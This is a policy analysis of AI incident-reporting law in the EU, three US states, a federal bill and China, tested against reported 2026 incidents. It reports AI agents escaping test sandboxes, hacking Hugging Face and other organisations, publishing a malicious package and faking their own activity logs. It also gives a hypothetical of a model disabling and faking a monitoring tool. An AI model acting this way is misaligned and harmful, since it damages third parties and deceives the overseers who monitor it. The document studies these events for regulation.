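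artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires developers to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. In EU law, "without undue delay" means as quickly as the circumstances allow. This standard is flexible, but it gives companies little help in deciding how soon they must report.

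The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, sets the missing deadlines. Companies that sign it agree to report infrastructure disruption within 2 days, deaths within 10 days and the other listed harms within 15 days, as in Article 73. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within 5 days, including the theft of a model and a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

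Signatories must update the AI Office on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It has tried to reassure companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

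The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. The Code's deadlines don't bind them, but a company that took a month to report a death would have trouble justifying the delay.

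The Act is less clear about which events developers have to report. It defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them, and the definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A developer could argue that if its model escaped but caused none of the four listed harms, the Act itself required no report, regardless of the Code. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, when many escapes are likely to happen.

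Lawyers disagree about whether the Act requires companies to report incidents like those of summer 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report its incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did, but warn that the Act may not require companies to report future incidents.

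### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 applied for a year before the Commission could fine developers for breaking it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that breaks the rules or ignores such a request, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its response.

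Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period matters less each month because the leading companies replace their models often.

The Commission started using its powers within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that in August it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, spoke publicly about its requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received them. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

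Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was assessing the replies by early December and that formal investigations could open that month.

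These exchanges are a useful precedent for China. A company's first account of an incident may leave out what a regulator most needs to know, so a reporting duty works much better if officials can ask follow-up questions and punish misleading answers.

### Flaws that attackers are already exploiting

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An example of a severe incident is an attacker inserting malicious code into an update.

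The Act has no special category for AI, so coverage depends on how a company supplies its product:

- An AI app that people install, or a smart speaker with an assistant inside, is covered, along with the company's servers that the product needs to work.
- A chatbot that people can use only through a website generally isn't covered. Separate cybersecurity rules apply to many online services.
- An open-weight model that someone publishes for free, outside any business activity, is exempt. For commercial releases, it is unclear whether a file of model parameters counts as software at all.
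- Medical devices and cars have their own rules.

Suppose the travel agent is an app on sale in Europe, and thieves have started stealing card numbers through its hidden-text flaw. The company finds out at 9:00 on a Monday. According to the European Commission's page on the reporting duties, *Cyber Resilience Act*, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, by 9:00 on Tuesday. Within 72 hours of the discovery, by 9:00 on Thursday, it must send a fuller notification describing the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the company and its users can do about it. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For severe incidents, the company has a month to send it.

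If nobody had exploited the flaw, the company wouldn't have to report it under these rules, whereas China's two-day duty would still apply.

Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards fit poorly into the European definition too. If a criminal tricks the AI app on his own laptop into helping him commit fraud, the manufacturer could argue that he exploited the flaw with the owner's permission, since he is the owner, even though the fraud harms other people.

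Companies file reports through a single online platform. Each report goes to the national computer emergency team in the country where the company has its main EU base and, in all but exceptional cases, simultaneously to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but can delay this on cybersecurity grounds.

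That exception is partly a response to critics. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists warned that reports of unpatched flaws would give many government agencies information that hackers could steal or intelligence services could misuse. Western researchers make much the same criticism of China's system. The EU's version carries less risk because attackers already know about the flaws that companies have to report, and the first report contains little technical detail. Some risk remains, since one group of attackers may know about a flaw that others don't.

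The reporting duty covers products that were already on sale when it began. The Act's main penalty for manufacturers that fail to report is a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines apply only from 11 December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty began.

### What users and the public learn

EU law distinguishes known risks from incidents, as Wang's sentence does. Once the rules for high-risk AI systems apply, providers will have to describe foreseeable risks in a system's instructions for use. Developers of general-purpose models already have to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on those models. Most information about incidents, however, goes to officials.

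| | Article 73 | Article 55 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | The serious incident, followed by the results of the investigation | The serious incident and possible corrective measures | The exploited flaw or severe incident, in three stages |
| Users | No general duty to tell them | No duty to tell them | Affected users, and sometimes all users, learn of the problem and how to protect themselves |
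| The public | Nothing, unless an authority issues or orders a warning | Nothing automatically, because reports are confidential | Nothing automatically, but authorities can issue a warning |

The job applicants in the Spanish example might therefore never find out why the retailer rejected them, unless an authority or the retailer chose to tell them. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to tell people if an incident also exposes their personal data and puts them at high risk. Reports under the AI Act can contain trade secrets, which is a fair reason to keep parts of them confidential, but not to keep the existence of every incident secret.

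### Unclear terms and overlapping reports

Companies complained early on that they couldn't tell what they would have to report. DLA Piper (2025) noted broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had warned that it would be hard to judge consistently which incidents are serious.

The Commission replied with its draft guidance on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for the finished version. The examples in the draft help, but it is inconsistent. One example of indirect harm is a single person who loses a loan because an AI system wrongly flagged them as unreliable, while a later passage limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to those on a large scale.

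Overlapping reporting duties are a bigger practical problem. If attackers steal customers' data through a flaw in a bank's AI app, the bank may have to report the theft under rules for financial firms and under the GDPR, while the app's manufacturer reports the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act. The deadlines, forms and recipients differ. The staff who file the reports may also be trying to stop the attack.

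The AI Act reduces duplicate reporting by requiring providers that already have equivalent duties under other EU law to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes this as a simplified regime for sectors such as critical infrastructure. Makers of AI-equipped toys and lifts may still have to report the same incident twice. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission asked companies for examples of overlaps and promised to explain later how the different laws fit together.

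The draft applies the simplified regime to AI that helps run power, water, gas and transport systems, which leaves very few cases for the AI Act's two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure disruption. The Act exempts only providers that have equivalent duties themselves, but the draft exempts the whole sector. A small software company that supplies a power plant might have no such duties, in which case the regulator would have to rely on the plant to report.

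### Harms that have to happen first

The draft guidance lists early warning as the first purpose of Article 73, but a provider only has to report an incident once it has caused serious harm. If a hospital's triage system ranks a dying patient as low priority and a nurse notices in time, Article 73 doesn't require the provider to report the error. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to provide data on related near misses, but only in reports on serious incidents.

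The Commission defends a strict threshold as a way to filter out incidents that authorities don't need to know about or act on. This is convincing for high-risk systems in general, because thousands of organisations will use them and small errors will be common, but much less so for the most capable models. Only a few companies build those models, so the AI Office could cope with reports of every serious near miss, including escapes that engineers stopped in time.

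Critics also point out that the system relies on companies to describe their own failures honestly. In November 2026, according to Uuk, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, arguing that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to examine models directly, but using that power requires engineers who can find problems that the developer missed or left out.

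## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

The United States has no federal law that makes AI developers report safety incidents, so three states have written their own. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share most of their wording and deal with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. None requires a company to report a vulnerability that hasn't led to an incident.

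### Which companies the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

A "large frontier developer" is one that also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, and only they face fines for failing to report an incident. New York and Illinois use the same two tests. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but amended its law to use revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

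Wang spoke of developers and operators, but the state laws don't cover companies that only run someone else's model. For example, a travel company that builds its booking agent on another firm's model has no duties under these laws.

None of the laws exempts foreign companies or open-weight models. Because affiliates' revenue counts, an AI laboratory inside a group the size of Alibaba would be a large developer as soon as one of its models passed the computing threshold. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so it could apply to a Chinese developer whose model a New York firm downloads. It would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

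### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All three laws are based on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

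A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

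The first and third items apply only if someone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft unless someone is hurt, and by then the warning is much less useful. The developer also doesn't have to report a model that copies itself to an outside server if engineers shut it down before it injures anyone.

Only the fourth item covers events that harm nobody, so it is the most useful for early warning, but it also leaves the most to the company's judgement. A developer that catches its model switching off a monitoring tool has to decide whether the model acted deceptively or by mistake, and whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that wants to avoid reporting can argue either point.

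The second item is also ambiguous. If a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon that could have killed thousands but kills ten, the developer probably has to report it, because a catastrophic risk materialised. But a lawyer could argue that the harm itself must reach the statutory scale.

### Deadlines and recipients

New York and Illinois copied California's four kinds of incident but shortened the deadline.

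| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened |
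| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
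| First yearly summary of incidents by the state | Due from 2027 | Due from 2028 | Due by January 2029 |
| Highest fine for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Suppose a large developer uses its own model to write code. At 9:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, engineers read logs showing that the model has been disabling a monitoring tool and faking the tool's output. Nobody was testing the model for this behaviour, and the developer concludes that it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer has until 9:00 on Thursday to report to New York and Illinois, and until 19 January to report to California.

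The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could cause disputes because its 72-hour deadline has two triggers, a formal determination "or" a reasonable belief. A company usually has grounds for a reasonable belief well before it formally determines anything, so a slow company might claim that its 72 hours began only when an internal committee made a decision. Illinois avoided this problem by keeping only the reasonable-belief test.

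A report to California can be very short. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. SB 53 doesn't require a final report on the cause, whereas China's cyber incident rules require a final report within 30 days. The New York office can write its own rules on what companies must submit after an incident, and it would do well to use that power.

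### What stays confidential

Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states, so a journalist can't obtain one by request. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first give serious weight to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Each state will publish a yearly summary without company names.

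Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can propose another reasonable schedule. Many of the most capable models stay inside a company for months before public release, and these summaries may be a regulator's only official information about that period. The summaries are also confidential, and the laws limit which staff may see them.

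Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the three states through the same channel as the companies, though officials don't have to review what they receive.

### What companies must publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Smaller developers must report only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, languages and any usage restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

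Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their model weights and respond to critical safety incidents. They must review it every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. California requires developers to describe how they approach each topic, while New York requires slightly more, a description "in detail" of how they handle it.

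Developers can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

These laws require disclosure only of catastrophic risks. A developer doesn't have to disclose that its model regularly gives dangerous medical advice, or that an agent built on the model buys tickets nobody asked for. Wang referred to disclosing "safety risks" without limiting them to catastrophes.

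### Vulnerabilities that have caused no incident

Under all three laws, a developer has no incident to report if it discovers a prompt that makes its model explain, at an expert's level, how to produce a nerve agent, and nobody outside the company has found that prompt. The same is true of ordinary security flaws, such as one that lets hidden text make the AI travel agent hand over a card number. China's two-day rule already covers many of those ordinary flaws, so the three states require less than China does on this point.

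Officials could still learn about a flaw indirectly. A company might include a serious one in its summary of risks from internal use, if it thinks the flaw affects those risks. New York's office could also try to require more reporting, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency.

The three laws also require large developers to comply with their own frameworks and allow fines if they don't. A developer whose framework promises to tell other laboratories about dangerous prompts would risk a fine for keeping one secret. This gives voluntary promises some force, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

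### Whistleblowers

Because a company decides whether an event qualifies, its employees may be the only people who can reveal a bad decision. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, or from using contracts to stop them from doing so. These employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

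These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the concerns with directors every quarter.

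If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Illinois has similar rules but goes further by amending its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI act in good faith. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's ordinary labour law.

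### Registration and fines

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must list in it the company's name, offices, contact people and major owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds at least 5%. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and those companies share the cost of running the responsible state office. Operating without a statement can cost a developer $1,000 a day. Illinois has almost the same system.

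New York can fine a company that fails to report an incident up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. The original bill allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the leading laboratories. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

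Only the state attorney general can seek these fines, and only from large developers. A start-up with little revenue that uses investors' money to train a frontier model must also report its incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the company has done what the act's section on frameworks and transparency requires, and does not audit the model itself.

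The audits begin on 1 January 2028, the same day as the duty to publish a framework. A company that becomes a large developer after that date gets 90 days to comply. Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may insist that the documents stay on its premises.

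The auditor's report describes any material departures from the rules and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the act, so the auditor doesn't directly check whether the company met its 72-hour deadline. But the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor checks whether the company follows that framework. A good auditor could notice if engineers had logged a serious event but nobody had asked whether it had to be reported. Such a check would suit China too, where the new industry standard already provides for a model audit.

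### Attempts to override state laws

Federal politicians have been trying to stop states from regulating AI since before any of these laws took effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Later that year Republicans left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article also describes a $150 million lobbying fight over the issue.

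President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. According to IAPP, the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law, so the three statutes remain valid unless a court or Congress overrides them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and it drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. The institute wanted the bill to override less state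 law and to include stronger federal powers.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a narrower bill on frontier models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they did so on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party, and that the bill went to two House committees. It has the most detailed federal proposal on incident reporting.

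The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows the states' list of four critical safety incidents but drops the words about death and injury. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident would require no harm, compared with one in the state laws. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so without the condition of injury, the phrase could cover anything from a model that escapes onto the internet to an agent that ignores a stop command for ten seconds.

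Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had happened. The June draft had allowed 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

The fine would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. Unlike the state fines, this one would apply to every frontier developer. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and could bring their own lawsuits against companies.

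According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The ban appears to cover existing duties too, because the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how people use AI.

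The bill gives the Under Secretary up to 180 days to set up the reporting channel. If the override took effect as soon as the president signed the law, companies could spend half a year with no working duty to report to anyone. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal channel opens.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. As of early December, no federal law had yet replaced the state laws.

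### State rules or a single federal rule?

Supporters of state laws say somebody has to act while Congress doesn't. The Springfield Business Journal reported that Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to legislate because many of them were captive to interests that profit from having no rules. California will have had a full year of reporting before any federal duty to report is enacted.

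States can also improve on one another's work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them "laboratories of democracy" whose laws could serve as a blueprint for Congress. New York shortened California's deadline, Illinois added audits, and the FRONTIER Act includes both changes, closely following the Illinois text on audits. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed its own version in June, a "reverse federalism" that would write state laws into federal law. But states also copy one another's mistakes, as New York and Illinois did when they adopted unchanged California's condition that someone must be hurt.

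California, New York and Illinois define an incident in the same words, so a company can write one short statement and send it to all three within 72 hours. This makes the usual argument for a federal law, that it prevents a patchwork of state rules, fairly weak for incident reporting. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* makes that argument, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects that New York's 72-hour deadline creates yet another unique state standard. Fifty different state definitions would be a real burden, but nothing like that exists yet.

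The states have also allowed for a single report without federal law overriding their own. Each can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own. New York would still require a copy of the report, and Illinois would accept the federal rule only if it included audits.

A better argument for federal reporting is that the federal government can do more with the reports. California's emergency office can't order a developer to suspend a model nationwide, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce do so for limited periods. The office also can't warn Beijing through the channel for AI incidents that the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up in September. California may pass its reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, so American diplomats could be running that channel without knowing about an incident that a developer had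 already reported to the state.

This supports a federal duty but doesn't show that the state duties must end. The strongest objection to overriding state law is that states could then require no more than the federal law does. If the federal definition of an incident had a gap, only Congress could fill it, which might take years. The FRONTIER Act reduces that concern by limiting the override to catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had objected to the June draft and now supports the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan. Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states require more, though a handful of very large companies would then have some duplicate paperwork.

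## Which of the AI incidents of 2026 would each set of rules have covered?

At the November briefing, Wang cited the year's AI safety incidents as a reason for countries to work together, without naming any. Phoenix supplied two examples from American laboratories. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and Anthropic had found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Both companies were testing their models at the time, and neither reported any injuries. These cases are hard for reporting rules to cover because lawmakers wrote most of the rules for products already in use or for large, visible harm.

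If every set of rules had applied to the OpenAI case, several might have required OpenAI to report the break-in, but none clearly would have.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It ran them in an isolated test environment without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The models, working as agents, got out onto the internet and searched for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's later technical report. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

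Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

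OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders took an internal server offline after discovering that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The next day, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner.

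The public still has no independent account of how OpenAI handled those signs. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour, but they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it investigated, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

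In all three cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was online. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

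On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which it had missed in July and found in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. A regulator that had received only the July account would have been misled about the cause.

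The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### The incident in which a Chinese model helped

Wang was most likely referring to Hugging Face when he said that a Chinese model had recently helped in an international emergency. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyse the July intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The restrictions may have limited the American models' help because requests to analyse an attack can closely resemble requests to plan one.

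This identification is an inference, since Wang's words in the Sina Finance news flash could also describe other emergencies. The incident also happened more than three months earlier, which is a little long ago for "recently". If the inference is right, Wang was citing an incident that China's rules would not clearly have required the model's developer to report.

### Would anyone have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

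The table applies each set of rules to this incident as if those rules had been in force in July 2026 and had covered all the companies involved. In reality, the New York and Illinois laws and the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act had not yet taken effect.

| Rules | Is the event reportable? | Does an internal test count? | Who reports | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: cyber incidents | Arguable | Clear yes | Hugging Face, if the damage was large enough; OpenAI's duty is arguable | 4 hours after detection |
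| China: product vulnerabilities | Clear yes, for the flaw in JFrog's software | Clear yes | JFrog | 8 July |
| EU: Article 73 of the AI Act | No | No | Nobody | No deadline |
| EU: Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Arguable | Arguable | OpenAI | 25 July, under the Code |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Arguable | Arguable | JFrog | 24 hours after learning of the attack |
| California | Arguable, though state officials said no | Arguable | OpenAI | 4 August |
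| New York and Illinois | Arguable | Arguable | OpenAI | 23 July |

### China: the damage may have been too small

China's incident rules cover harm to networks and data whatever the cause, so an attack by a model under test counts like any other. Hugging Face would have had to report the attack if the harm was large enough, for example if it had directly lost 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) or leaked the personal information of a million people. OpenAI describes the internal data its agents accessed as limited, so the answer could depend on how much the repairs cost and whether officials count repairs as a direct loss. Officials could also use the open-ended category for serious threats to the public interest, and an attack that AI agents carried out on their own could reasonably qualify.

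OpenAI developed the agents, and they broke into its own network. As the network's operator, OpenAI might have had a duty to report the incident, but it says customer data and product availability weren't affected. This suggests the incident was at the lowest level, which companies don't have to report. The rules don't clearly require a developer to report damage on someone else's network.

China's vulnerability rules would have required an earlier report, from JFrog rather than OpenAI. JFrog learned of the first flaw on 6 July and would have had two days to tell MIIT, so its report would have arrived three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. But the report would have looked like one about an ordinary software bug, because JFrog would have had to describe only the product, the flaw and the harm it could do. It would not have had to say that AI agents had found the flaw during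 a test and used it to take over a server.

### The EU: a strong case only under the voluntary code

Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't apply, because OpenAI's models weren't high-risk systems. Article 55 might, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't fit stolen code and passwords well. The nearest category is serious harm to property, and it's debatable whether a hacked server qualifies.

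The Act also excludes testing before a model goes on the market. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, though in a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI therefore couldn't rely on the exclusion for all of the hacking.

The Code of Practice gives a firmer answer, because OpenAI had promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

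The Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws that an attacker has exploited without the system owner's permission. JFrog's duty under the Act would therefore depend on whether OpenAI's own agents count as an attacker when they did something OpenAI hadn't allowed on OpenAI's own server.

### The US states: did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Within days, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the three state laws to the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a kind of harm that didn't occur. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it has three conditions.

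One condition is that the model used deception. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this was met, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the condition much easier to meet.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads SB 53 as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

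The hardest condition is that the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that the losses were limited and fell far short of the mass harm the laws describe. But OpenAI (2026) itself called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". If agents can break into a well-defended company without being told to, a large autonomous cyberattack becomes easier to imagine.

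California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR published its findings about the logs. The state attorney general has announced his own investigation.

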